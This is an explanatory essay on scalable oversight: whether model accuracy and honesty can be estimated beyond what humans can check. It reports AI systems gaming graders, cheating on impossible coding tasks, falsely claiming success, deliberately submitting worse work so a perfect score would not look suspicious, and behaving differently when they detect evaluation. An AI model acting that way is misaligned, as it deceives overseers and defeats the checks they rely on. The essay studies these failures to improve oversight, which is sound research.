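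They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is what the agent considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that is not truthful. An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. An *evaluation simulator* gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. It corresponds to the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

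The theorems cover two cases:

- **Flawed feedback in training.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and is therefore dishonest.
- **Perfect feedback in training.** If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

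A mistake is *learnable* if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose reviewers label programs and wrongly pass 70% of those with a certain subtle bug. An agent that recognises the bug is rewarded 70% of the time if it calls such a program correct and 30% of the time if it calls it incorrect, so it gets more reward for the dishonest answer. If the reviewers missed the bug only 20% of the time, the honest answer would be rewarded 80% of the time, and their mistakes would only add noise unless the agent could predict which programs they would get wrong.

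The theorem on flawed feedback applies to weak labels on hard cases. In world B, graders accept 80% of the wrong answers, so a model rewarded for matching their verdicts does best by accepting wrong answers too. Even trusted labels might contain learnable mistakes. If 80 of the 8,000 trusted labels were wrong, all because of one recognisable kind of flaw, a model that reported the truth would match 99% of the labels, while a simulator would match all of them.

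But the theorem assumes an agent that gets the best possible reward, and real training might never quite reach that reward. An agent that is optimal only on the training cases must copy the evaluator's mistakes there, but it will keep copying them in new situations only if it still acts to maximise the evaluator's approval.

The theorem on perfect feedback requires less of the labels but reaches a weaker conclusion. In the proof, the goals of telling the truth and matching the evaluator lead to the same answers throughout training but different ones afterwards. This is the two-worlds argument with two goals in place of two worlds. *Indifferent* means that, for all the developers know, the method could produce an agent with either goal. The theorem therefore shows that developers in this position can't be certain of getting an honest agent, but not how likely they are to get one.

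Real training methods are probably biased towards either the truth or the human's judgement. People who rely on what a stronger model already knows assume that the bias is towards the truth, and the theorem neither supports nor refutes that assumption.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. But when the observations do not determine the answer, even an honest agent can be wrong. If the model in world B can't tell that its plausible mistakes are mistakes, it will honestly report them as right. All of the theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover the case where the model has no concept corresponding to the question.

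### Modelling what people believe

More information about the evaluator can remove the ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers had known that the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball, they could have rewarded grasping instead of what the hand did.

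In Lang and Forré's theory, any behaviour has certain features, each present to some degree, and a person likes or dislikes each feature by a fixed amount, called its weight. The value of the behaviour is

value = the sum over features of (actual strength × weight),

but the person's feedback is

feedback = the sum over features of (believed strength × weight).

A *human belief model* lists the features and specifies the actual and believed strength of each. The developers don't know the weights and try to recover them from the feedback. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if each combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person believes they have seen. They prove that the feedback then determines the value of every behaviour.

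Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented scores. A reviewer gives 10 points to a working program because they don't notice its security flaw. This score contains no information about flaws, so they could have any weight, even a positive one. The reviewer then notices a flaw in another working program and gives it −40. "Working" must therefore be worth 10 and "flawed" −50, so the first program is really worth −40, not 10.

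This method resembles inverting the noise rates, because both use knowledge of how people make mistakes to undo the effects. This method doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the developers use information from outside the feedback to correct it before training.

That information is hard to get. In the example, somebody has to know that the first program has a flaw and that the reviewer missed it. The theorem lets developers work out what people want, given the facts about what the AI did. For the 2,000 hard answers, those facts include whether each answer is right, which nobody knows.

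The belief model does not have to be exact. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a richer one that *covers* the true model, meaning that it can reproduce every pairing of values and feedback that the true model allows. The richer model must itself be complete. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest building it from large pretrained models, whose internal features might include the human concepts. Developers would then again be relying on what the stronger model has learned.

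### What current methods pick up

Simple methods might find the truth if it were the most prominent property in a model's representation of an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods still work when another property is also prominent.

Researchers have compared several ways to get true answers from a model without true labels for the hard questions. Many used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Some probes learned from easy labelled statements comparing numbers. Others learned without labels through contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so do opinions, since someone who agrees with a statement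 normally disagrees with its negation.

In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Canavan and colleagues added a cue that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The cue carried no information about which solution was correct, but most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, the accuracy of most methods stayed within 5 points of its original level, and within 2 when they changed the tense of the verbs.

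In another test, the prompt asked whether claims from a political fact-checking site were accurate. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy, except for methods that combined many probes of one type.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. An ideal method would score the opinions near the middle of the scale. Some methods ranked maths solutions well, but every method without true labels was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

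Easy labels did help in one test, which was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when all, or 99%, of the available examples were safe. With the larger of two models, the probe trained only on number comparisons ranked a malicious sequence of commands above a safe one 87% of the time, and no other method exceeded 75%. With the smaller model, the same probe reached only 67%. Combining easy labels with the label-free methods gave better results in some tests, but not reliably.

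These experiments used only Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with no training after pretraining, and did not let them reason before answering. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so they don't show that those methods fail in the same way. A fictional character's agreement is only a stand-in for what people would conclude. Still, the results count against the hope that truth will stand out on its own, and opinions were among the properties that most often displaced it.

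### Whether training moves models towards the grader

The rule a model follows may also change during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a grader scores the results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this leads a model to follow the grader rather than its users or developers. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

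They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders value finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing their work.

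A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 points. (Both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap is more informative than either figure alone.)

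The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's. Otherwise, a model that learns that graders like a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please users. Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training because models sometimes recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. To check the method, they trained versions of another model to please a known authority, such as users or the grader, and the method identified the right one.

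Similar comparisons covered three matters of coding style that have no right answer, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions of o3 followed the grader more often, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied by task.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model reports the truth about an answer that is hard to check. They concern promises and coding style, and the o3 results come from a single training run. But a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward is close to an evaluation simulator, and this run moved o3 in that direction. Even if pretraining makes models tend to report the truth, as optimists about weak-to-strong generalization hope, later training against an imperfect grader could weaken that tendency.

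### Evidence other than labels

Højmark and colleagues' method suggests a way to tell the two rules apart without knowing any correct answers. Developers could change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its verdict on a hard proof changes. A model that reports the truth should give the same verdict. However, an unchanged verdict is weaker evidence about the model's honesty than a changed one, because the model may not have recalled the new belief. In some of the coding environments, models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them.

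Developers can also compare a model's judgements of hard answers with people's. If the two often differ, the model is not simply predicting those people's judgements. It could still be simulating a more thorough person, like the imagined observer who checks for all hundred flaws.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which rule it is following. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a Claude model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But written reasoning doesn't always show the rule. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model acted on the grader without mentioning it.

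Internal activations could provide more direct evidence, because even when a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answer, the translator's depends on the model's representation of the diamond and the simulator's on a representation of what a person would think. If developers could find and suppress the representation of what a person would think, only the simulator's answers should change.

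Højmark and colleagues describe two findings from Anthropic that come close to this. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the model's activations in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned.

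As of December 2026, such tools can alert developers that a model is taking its grader into account, but they can't reliably show whether the model's verdict on a particular hard answer is true. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, most of the methods misled by an irrelevant opinion were themselves probes of internal activations.

Developers can't tell from labels on cases that people judge correctly whether a pattern of activations represents "this answer is right" or "people would think this answer is right". To find out, they need cases where the truth is known but people would get it wrong, such as those in which a trusted operator deceives the observers. Even these cases don't rule out that the pattern represents what the operator would think.

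## Can the extrapolation be tested without labels from the region?

Developers who extrapolate past d = 0.8 want to check the result before they rely on it, but they have no trusted labels there. The obvious substitute is to pretend that the boundary is lower than it is.

### Hiding the hardest labels

In the running example, researchers could set aside the trusted labels between d = 0.6 and d = 0.8 and fit a line to the rest. The average difficulty in the hidden band is 0.7, so the line predicts that the share of right answers there is

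0.95 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.775.

They then look at the hidden labels and find that 77.5% of the 2,000 answers in the band are right, exactly as predicted.

If only 65% of the hidden answers had been right, the line would have failed inside the checkable region, and there would be no reason to trust it outside that region. But worlds A and B both pass the test, because they are identical up to d = 0.8. The test can refute an assumption about how accuracy changes with difficulty, but it cannot confirm that the assumption holds past the boundary.

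Saengkyongam and colleagues call this kind of test extrapolation-aware cross-validation. They propose scoring a method twice, once on cases held out at random and once on cases outside the range of the training data. A large difference between the scores suggests that one of the method's assumptions is false.

Pfister and Bühlmann ran both versions on real data, predicting the dry mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown, and the age of abalone (a shellfish) from measurements such as length. They sorted each dataset by size into eight groups, hid one group at a time, and calculated intervals that should have contained 80% of the hidden outcomes. Standard methods came close to 80% on random groups but fell short on some of the sorted ones. Intervals that allowed for extrapolation, by assuming that slopes stay within their observed limits, avoided this shortfall but were sometimes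 wider than necessary. Pfister and Bühlmann find this encouraging but say that any mathematical guarantee for extrapolation must rest on "uncheckable conditions". Six of the eight groups had data on both sides, so hiding any one of these left a gap in the data rather than an open end like the one at d = 0.8.

Hydrologists have the same problem when they test models of how water evaporates from land. They often train a model on every measuring site except one, then predict the site they left out. *Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology* (2024) warns that this test shows how a model performs within the range of observed conditions, but not in unknown ones.

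Choosing a band to hide is also harder with real answers. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for humans barely correlates with difficulty for models, so the answers people find hardest may be easy for the model.

### Why the limit of human checking is not an arbitrary point

How much a pass should reassure us depends on where we think the pattern might break. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the model's accuracy never collapses, and a 50% chance that it collapses at some difficulty, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Trusted labels that show no collapse up to d = 0.8 rule out four-fifths of the possible breaking points. The chance of a collapse past the boundary is then

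0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 17%.

Suppose instead that any collapse would come exactly where people can no longer check answers. The same labels then provide no evidence against a collapse, and the chance of one stays at 50%.

One reason to expect trouble at the boundary is that graders' errors change there. When researchers hide the trusted labels between 0.6 and 0.8, people can still judge those answers, so any weak labels in that band come from graders who can mostly tell right from wrong. A correction that uses those weak labels may therefore work in the hidden band but fail past the boundary.

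Training is another reason. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model on human approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers can spot 50. If training removes 45 of those 50 and none of the others, reviewers can spot only 5 of the 55 that remain. The total has almost halved, but the share that reviewers miss has risen from 50% to 91%.

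Results on the hidden band would therefore look good partly because the model had received reliable feedback there. Developers could make the test fairer by also withholding feedback on that band during training.

Bowkis and colleagues also note that some misbehaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. In a similar test, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Testers could recognise these failures because they knew in advance that no honest solution existed. An AI agent may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. For example, it might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

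### Training proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues call the work that developers want a model to do the *true task*, and the easier work they train it on a *training proxy*. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. A model that gets good at the proxy may learn a lot about what drives other models' behaviour, which could help it design experiments. But if the existing evaluations don't measure honesty well, the model may only learn to predict flawed tests.

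To find out how well the skill transferred, someone would have to judge the experiments the model designed. If people could do this reliably, they would not have needed the proxy. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that developers cannot directly measure how well a model generalizes to a task if they cannot evaluate its performance on that task.

They see two ways around this. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization that predicts which proxies transfer, so nobody has to score the true task. Or they could improve evaluation of the true task, perhaps with debate or another form of scalable oversight. Developers could tolerate a slow, expensive evaluation because they could train on the proxy and use the evaluation only to check the result.

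Researchers could test a theory of generalization only on tasks with known answers, so using it past d = 0.8 would still be extrapolation. The theory would deserve more trust than a fitted line if it explained why transfer succeeds and had correctly predicted some failures. Only better evaluation would provide trusted labels past that point.

### Stand-ins for uncheckable cases

Research on either approach needs practice tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can check but novices cannot, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended.

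Experiments of the first kind are called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes them, a non-expert supervises a model using an oversight technique, and an expert then judges the result. The technique works well if the model does nearly as well under the non-expert as it would under the expert.

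This imitates the real problem better than hiding labels does, because the supervisor really cannot check the answers. In the running example, developers could recruit novices who can verify answers only up to d = 0.5 and use experts' labels to score the novices' verdicts from 0.5 to 0.8. If novices with AI help were right 90% of the time in that range, developers might hope that experts with the same help would do as well from 0.8 to 1. That assumes going beyond expert knowledge is like going from novice to expert.

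Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, give a reason to doubt this. In a well-known 2022 experiment, people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

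In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that needed specialist knowledge and that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Showing participants arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, participants checked the model's answers by searching online. They became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

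A stand-in from a different domain can also mislead, even when its labels are all correct. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared reward models trained on correct labels from one domain with others trained on correct labels from the test domain. The first group scored 5.22 points lower on average. Replacing that group's correct labels with a weaker model's lowered scores by only another 0.23 to 2.83 points, depending on the method, so most of the loss came from the change of domain.

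Using research completed after a model's training data ended avoids the gap between novices and experts, because not even the best experts knew the results when the data ended. Bowkis and colleagues note that there are more such problems for older models, since more research has been completed in the time since. But older models are also weaker, so developers would have to assume that what they find also holds for stronger models.

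A more basic difficulty is that a model's answers can be scored only on the questions people have managed to settle. Suppose researchers have settled half of the questions that were open when a model's data ended, and the model answered 90% of those correctly. If we assume nothing about the unsettled half, the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. To narrow this range, researchers have to assume that the unsettled questions resemble the settled ones, but they may be unsettled because they are harder to check.

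### Tests of behaviour

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about *alignment*, the property of behaving as intended in every situation. As with worlds A and B, evaluators who can observe a model in only a limited set of situations cannot tell apart two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in all of those situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

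The paper also covers models that can detect signs of a test and then behave differently. Its simulation shows how badly this could mislead evaluators. An agent has to cross a grid containing lava, using a bridge that always has visible guardrails during evaluation. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, while another takes risky shortcuts when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 evaluation episodes, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the failure rates rose to 0.024% and 48.4%.

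The theorem assumes that the set of possible hypotheses contains such a pair. Without this assumption the result no longer follows, just as world B is ruled out if we allow only straight lines. Santos-Grueiro accepts that evaluators might identify a model's behaviour everywhere if the model were simple enough. A common objection is that training favours simple rules, so it would rarely produce a model that behaves one way in tests and another way elsewhere.

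Santos-Grueiro replies with an experiment in which about 1,500 training examples were enough to teach a small Llama model to give one label when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in real use. The model did this perfectly on new questions. Santos-Grueiro concludes that a preference for simple rules does not rule out such behaviour in practice.

The experiment shows that language models can learn a rule of this kind through ordinary training. It doesn't show that they would learn one on their own, because the training examples included the behaviour for real use as well as for evaluation. In the running example, this would be like training a model on wrong labels past d = 0.8 and then finding that it gives wrong answers there. The learned rule also broke down when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. The model then gave the intended label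 in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and gave the label for real use in only one of the 1,440 cases that called for it. Rich hypothesis spaces are therefore realistic, but we don't yet know how often normal training leads to a harmful rule.

Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only to the extent that it can tell them apart. If V is the difference in behaviour, measured from 0 to 1, and I is the amount of information the model's observations carry about which setting it is in, then

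V ≤ √(2I).

Evaluators can therefore reduce the risk by making tests look like real use. This helps much less at the limit of human checking, because a model that can estimate how hard a problem is can also estimate whether humans could check the answer.

### When going beyond the data is reasonable

The two-worlds argument applies to almost every belief about the future. Every sunrise so far is compatible with a world in which the sun doesn't rise tomorrow. All induction goes beyond its data, yet some of it deserves great confidence, so someone who defends an extrapolation past d = 0.8 can reasonably ask why it should have to meet a higher standard.

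In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith defends the hidden-band test. If people can evaluate physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Carlsmith regards the result as evidence about level 3, and thinks that studying AI behaviour in this way can be extremely powerful, except when an AI deliberately misleads its developers about how it will generalise.

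Repeated success makes the case stronger. Suppose developers have extrapolated across ten boundaries and found no break at any of them. A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success at the next one at

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 92%.

The formula assumes that the next boundary is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Ten hidden bands below d = 0.8 would not justify that assumption, because people could check the answers on both sides of each one. Old extrapolations into regions that nobody could check at the time would be much better evidence. As proof checkers and other tools extend what people can verify, developers can check whether those extrapolations were correct.

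Testing extrapolation across more than one kind of boundary also helps. *Skaling* (2026) tests formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. It repeatedly fits them to small training runs, then checks their predictions for larger models, more data, and both at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A method tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise.

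That is impressive evidence of generalization, but the researchers could measure the result each time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on the same study, therefore limits its conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and says the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

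Understanding the mechanism can justify extrapolating even further. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring gravity in a laboratory and using the result to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. Physics explains why the measurement applies outside the laboratory. They contrast this with using a drug trial on adults to predict the drug's effect on infants, where scientists only partly understand the mechanism.

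Partial knowledge is sometimes enough to extrapolate. Engineers use *extreme value theory* to estimate the risk of floods higher than any on record. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that some of the theory's assumptions hold for many classes of model, so a researcher doesn't need to know which model is correct. The researcher must still believe that the real process belongs to one of those classes.

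For the hard answers, a mechanism might be that long proofs consist of the same kinds of steps as short ones. If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, 98% of 20-step proofs and 82% of 200-step proofs will be right. Experts could test this by checking short proofs and random steps from long ones. The prediction would fail if long proofs needed a kind of step that nobody could check. A mechanism inside the model, such as a representation of whether an answer is right, could also justify extrapolation, but the methods for finding one that Canavan and colleagues tested often picked up other properties.

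A good track record or a tested mechanism can therefore make world A much more likely than world B. Developers don't yet have either for most work that humans can't check.

### What a supervisor can do

A supervisor deciding whether to use the 10,000 answers should first state the assumption behind any estimate. The 82.5% estimate is based on the assumption that accuracy keeps falling by 2.5 points for every 0.1 of difficulty past d = 0.8, even though nobody could correct the model's mistakes there. Once this is stated, people who know how the model was trained can see what to object to.

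The supervisor should also report accuracy for each region separately, because a single figure for the whole pool hides the difference. Trusted labels show that 85% of the 8,000 checkable answers are right, while 72.5% of the 2,000 hard ones are right if the assumption holds. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) similarly recommends separate evaluation of a weaker model's blind spots when that model trains a stronger one, because the stronger model can be confidently wrong there and overall accuracy doesn't show it.

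The next step is to weaken the assumption and see when the decision changes. The sensitivity analysis for L covered accuracy that falls faster past the boundary but not accuracy that drops suddenly. If accuracy drops at d = 0.8 and then follows the same slope as before, the results are:

| Sudden drop at the boundary | Share right among the hard answers | Share right in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
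| None (world A) | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| 2.5 points | 70% | 82% |
| 12.5 points | 60% | 80% |
| 30 points | 42.5% | 76.5% |
| To zero (world B) | 0% | 68% |

A supervisor can tolerate a drop of 12.5 points if 80% of the whole pool must be right, but only 2.5 points if 70% of the hard answers must be right.

If the decision could go either way, moving the boundary is a better use of effort than collecting more labels below it. Even a slow and expensive procedure can be worthwhile. Suppose it can reliably check any hard answer, and the supervisor uses it on a random 50 of the 2,000 hard answers. If 36 of those are right, the estimate for the hard answers is 72%, give or take 12 points. The range for the whole pool is then about 5 points wide, compared with 20 points when no assumptions were made.

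Specialists who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out wrong ones, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking them to do so. A cardiologist, for instance, might not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but be sure that it isn't a heart condition. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will choose the excluded option a third of the time, so if it chooses the excluded option on 10% of questions, it is wrong on about 30%. This estimate will be too low if specialists mostly rule out obvious mistakes that the model would never make.

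Where the range stays wide, how far to rely on the hard answers depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer gains g and a wrong one costs c, using an answer is worthwhile on average when its chance of being right is above

c / (c + g).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 50%. As long as accuracy changes by no more than 20 points for every 0.1 of difficulty, at least 55% of the hard answers are right, so on average they meet this threshold. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 80%, and the hard answers fall short even in world A.

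The formula assumes that the supervisor can absorb the losses, which may not be true when the answers are part of an argument that a powerful AI system is safe. In that case, the supervisor should not rely on the hard answers until someone can check them.
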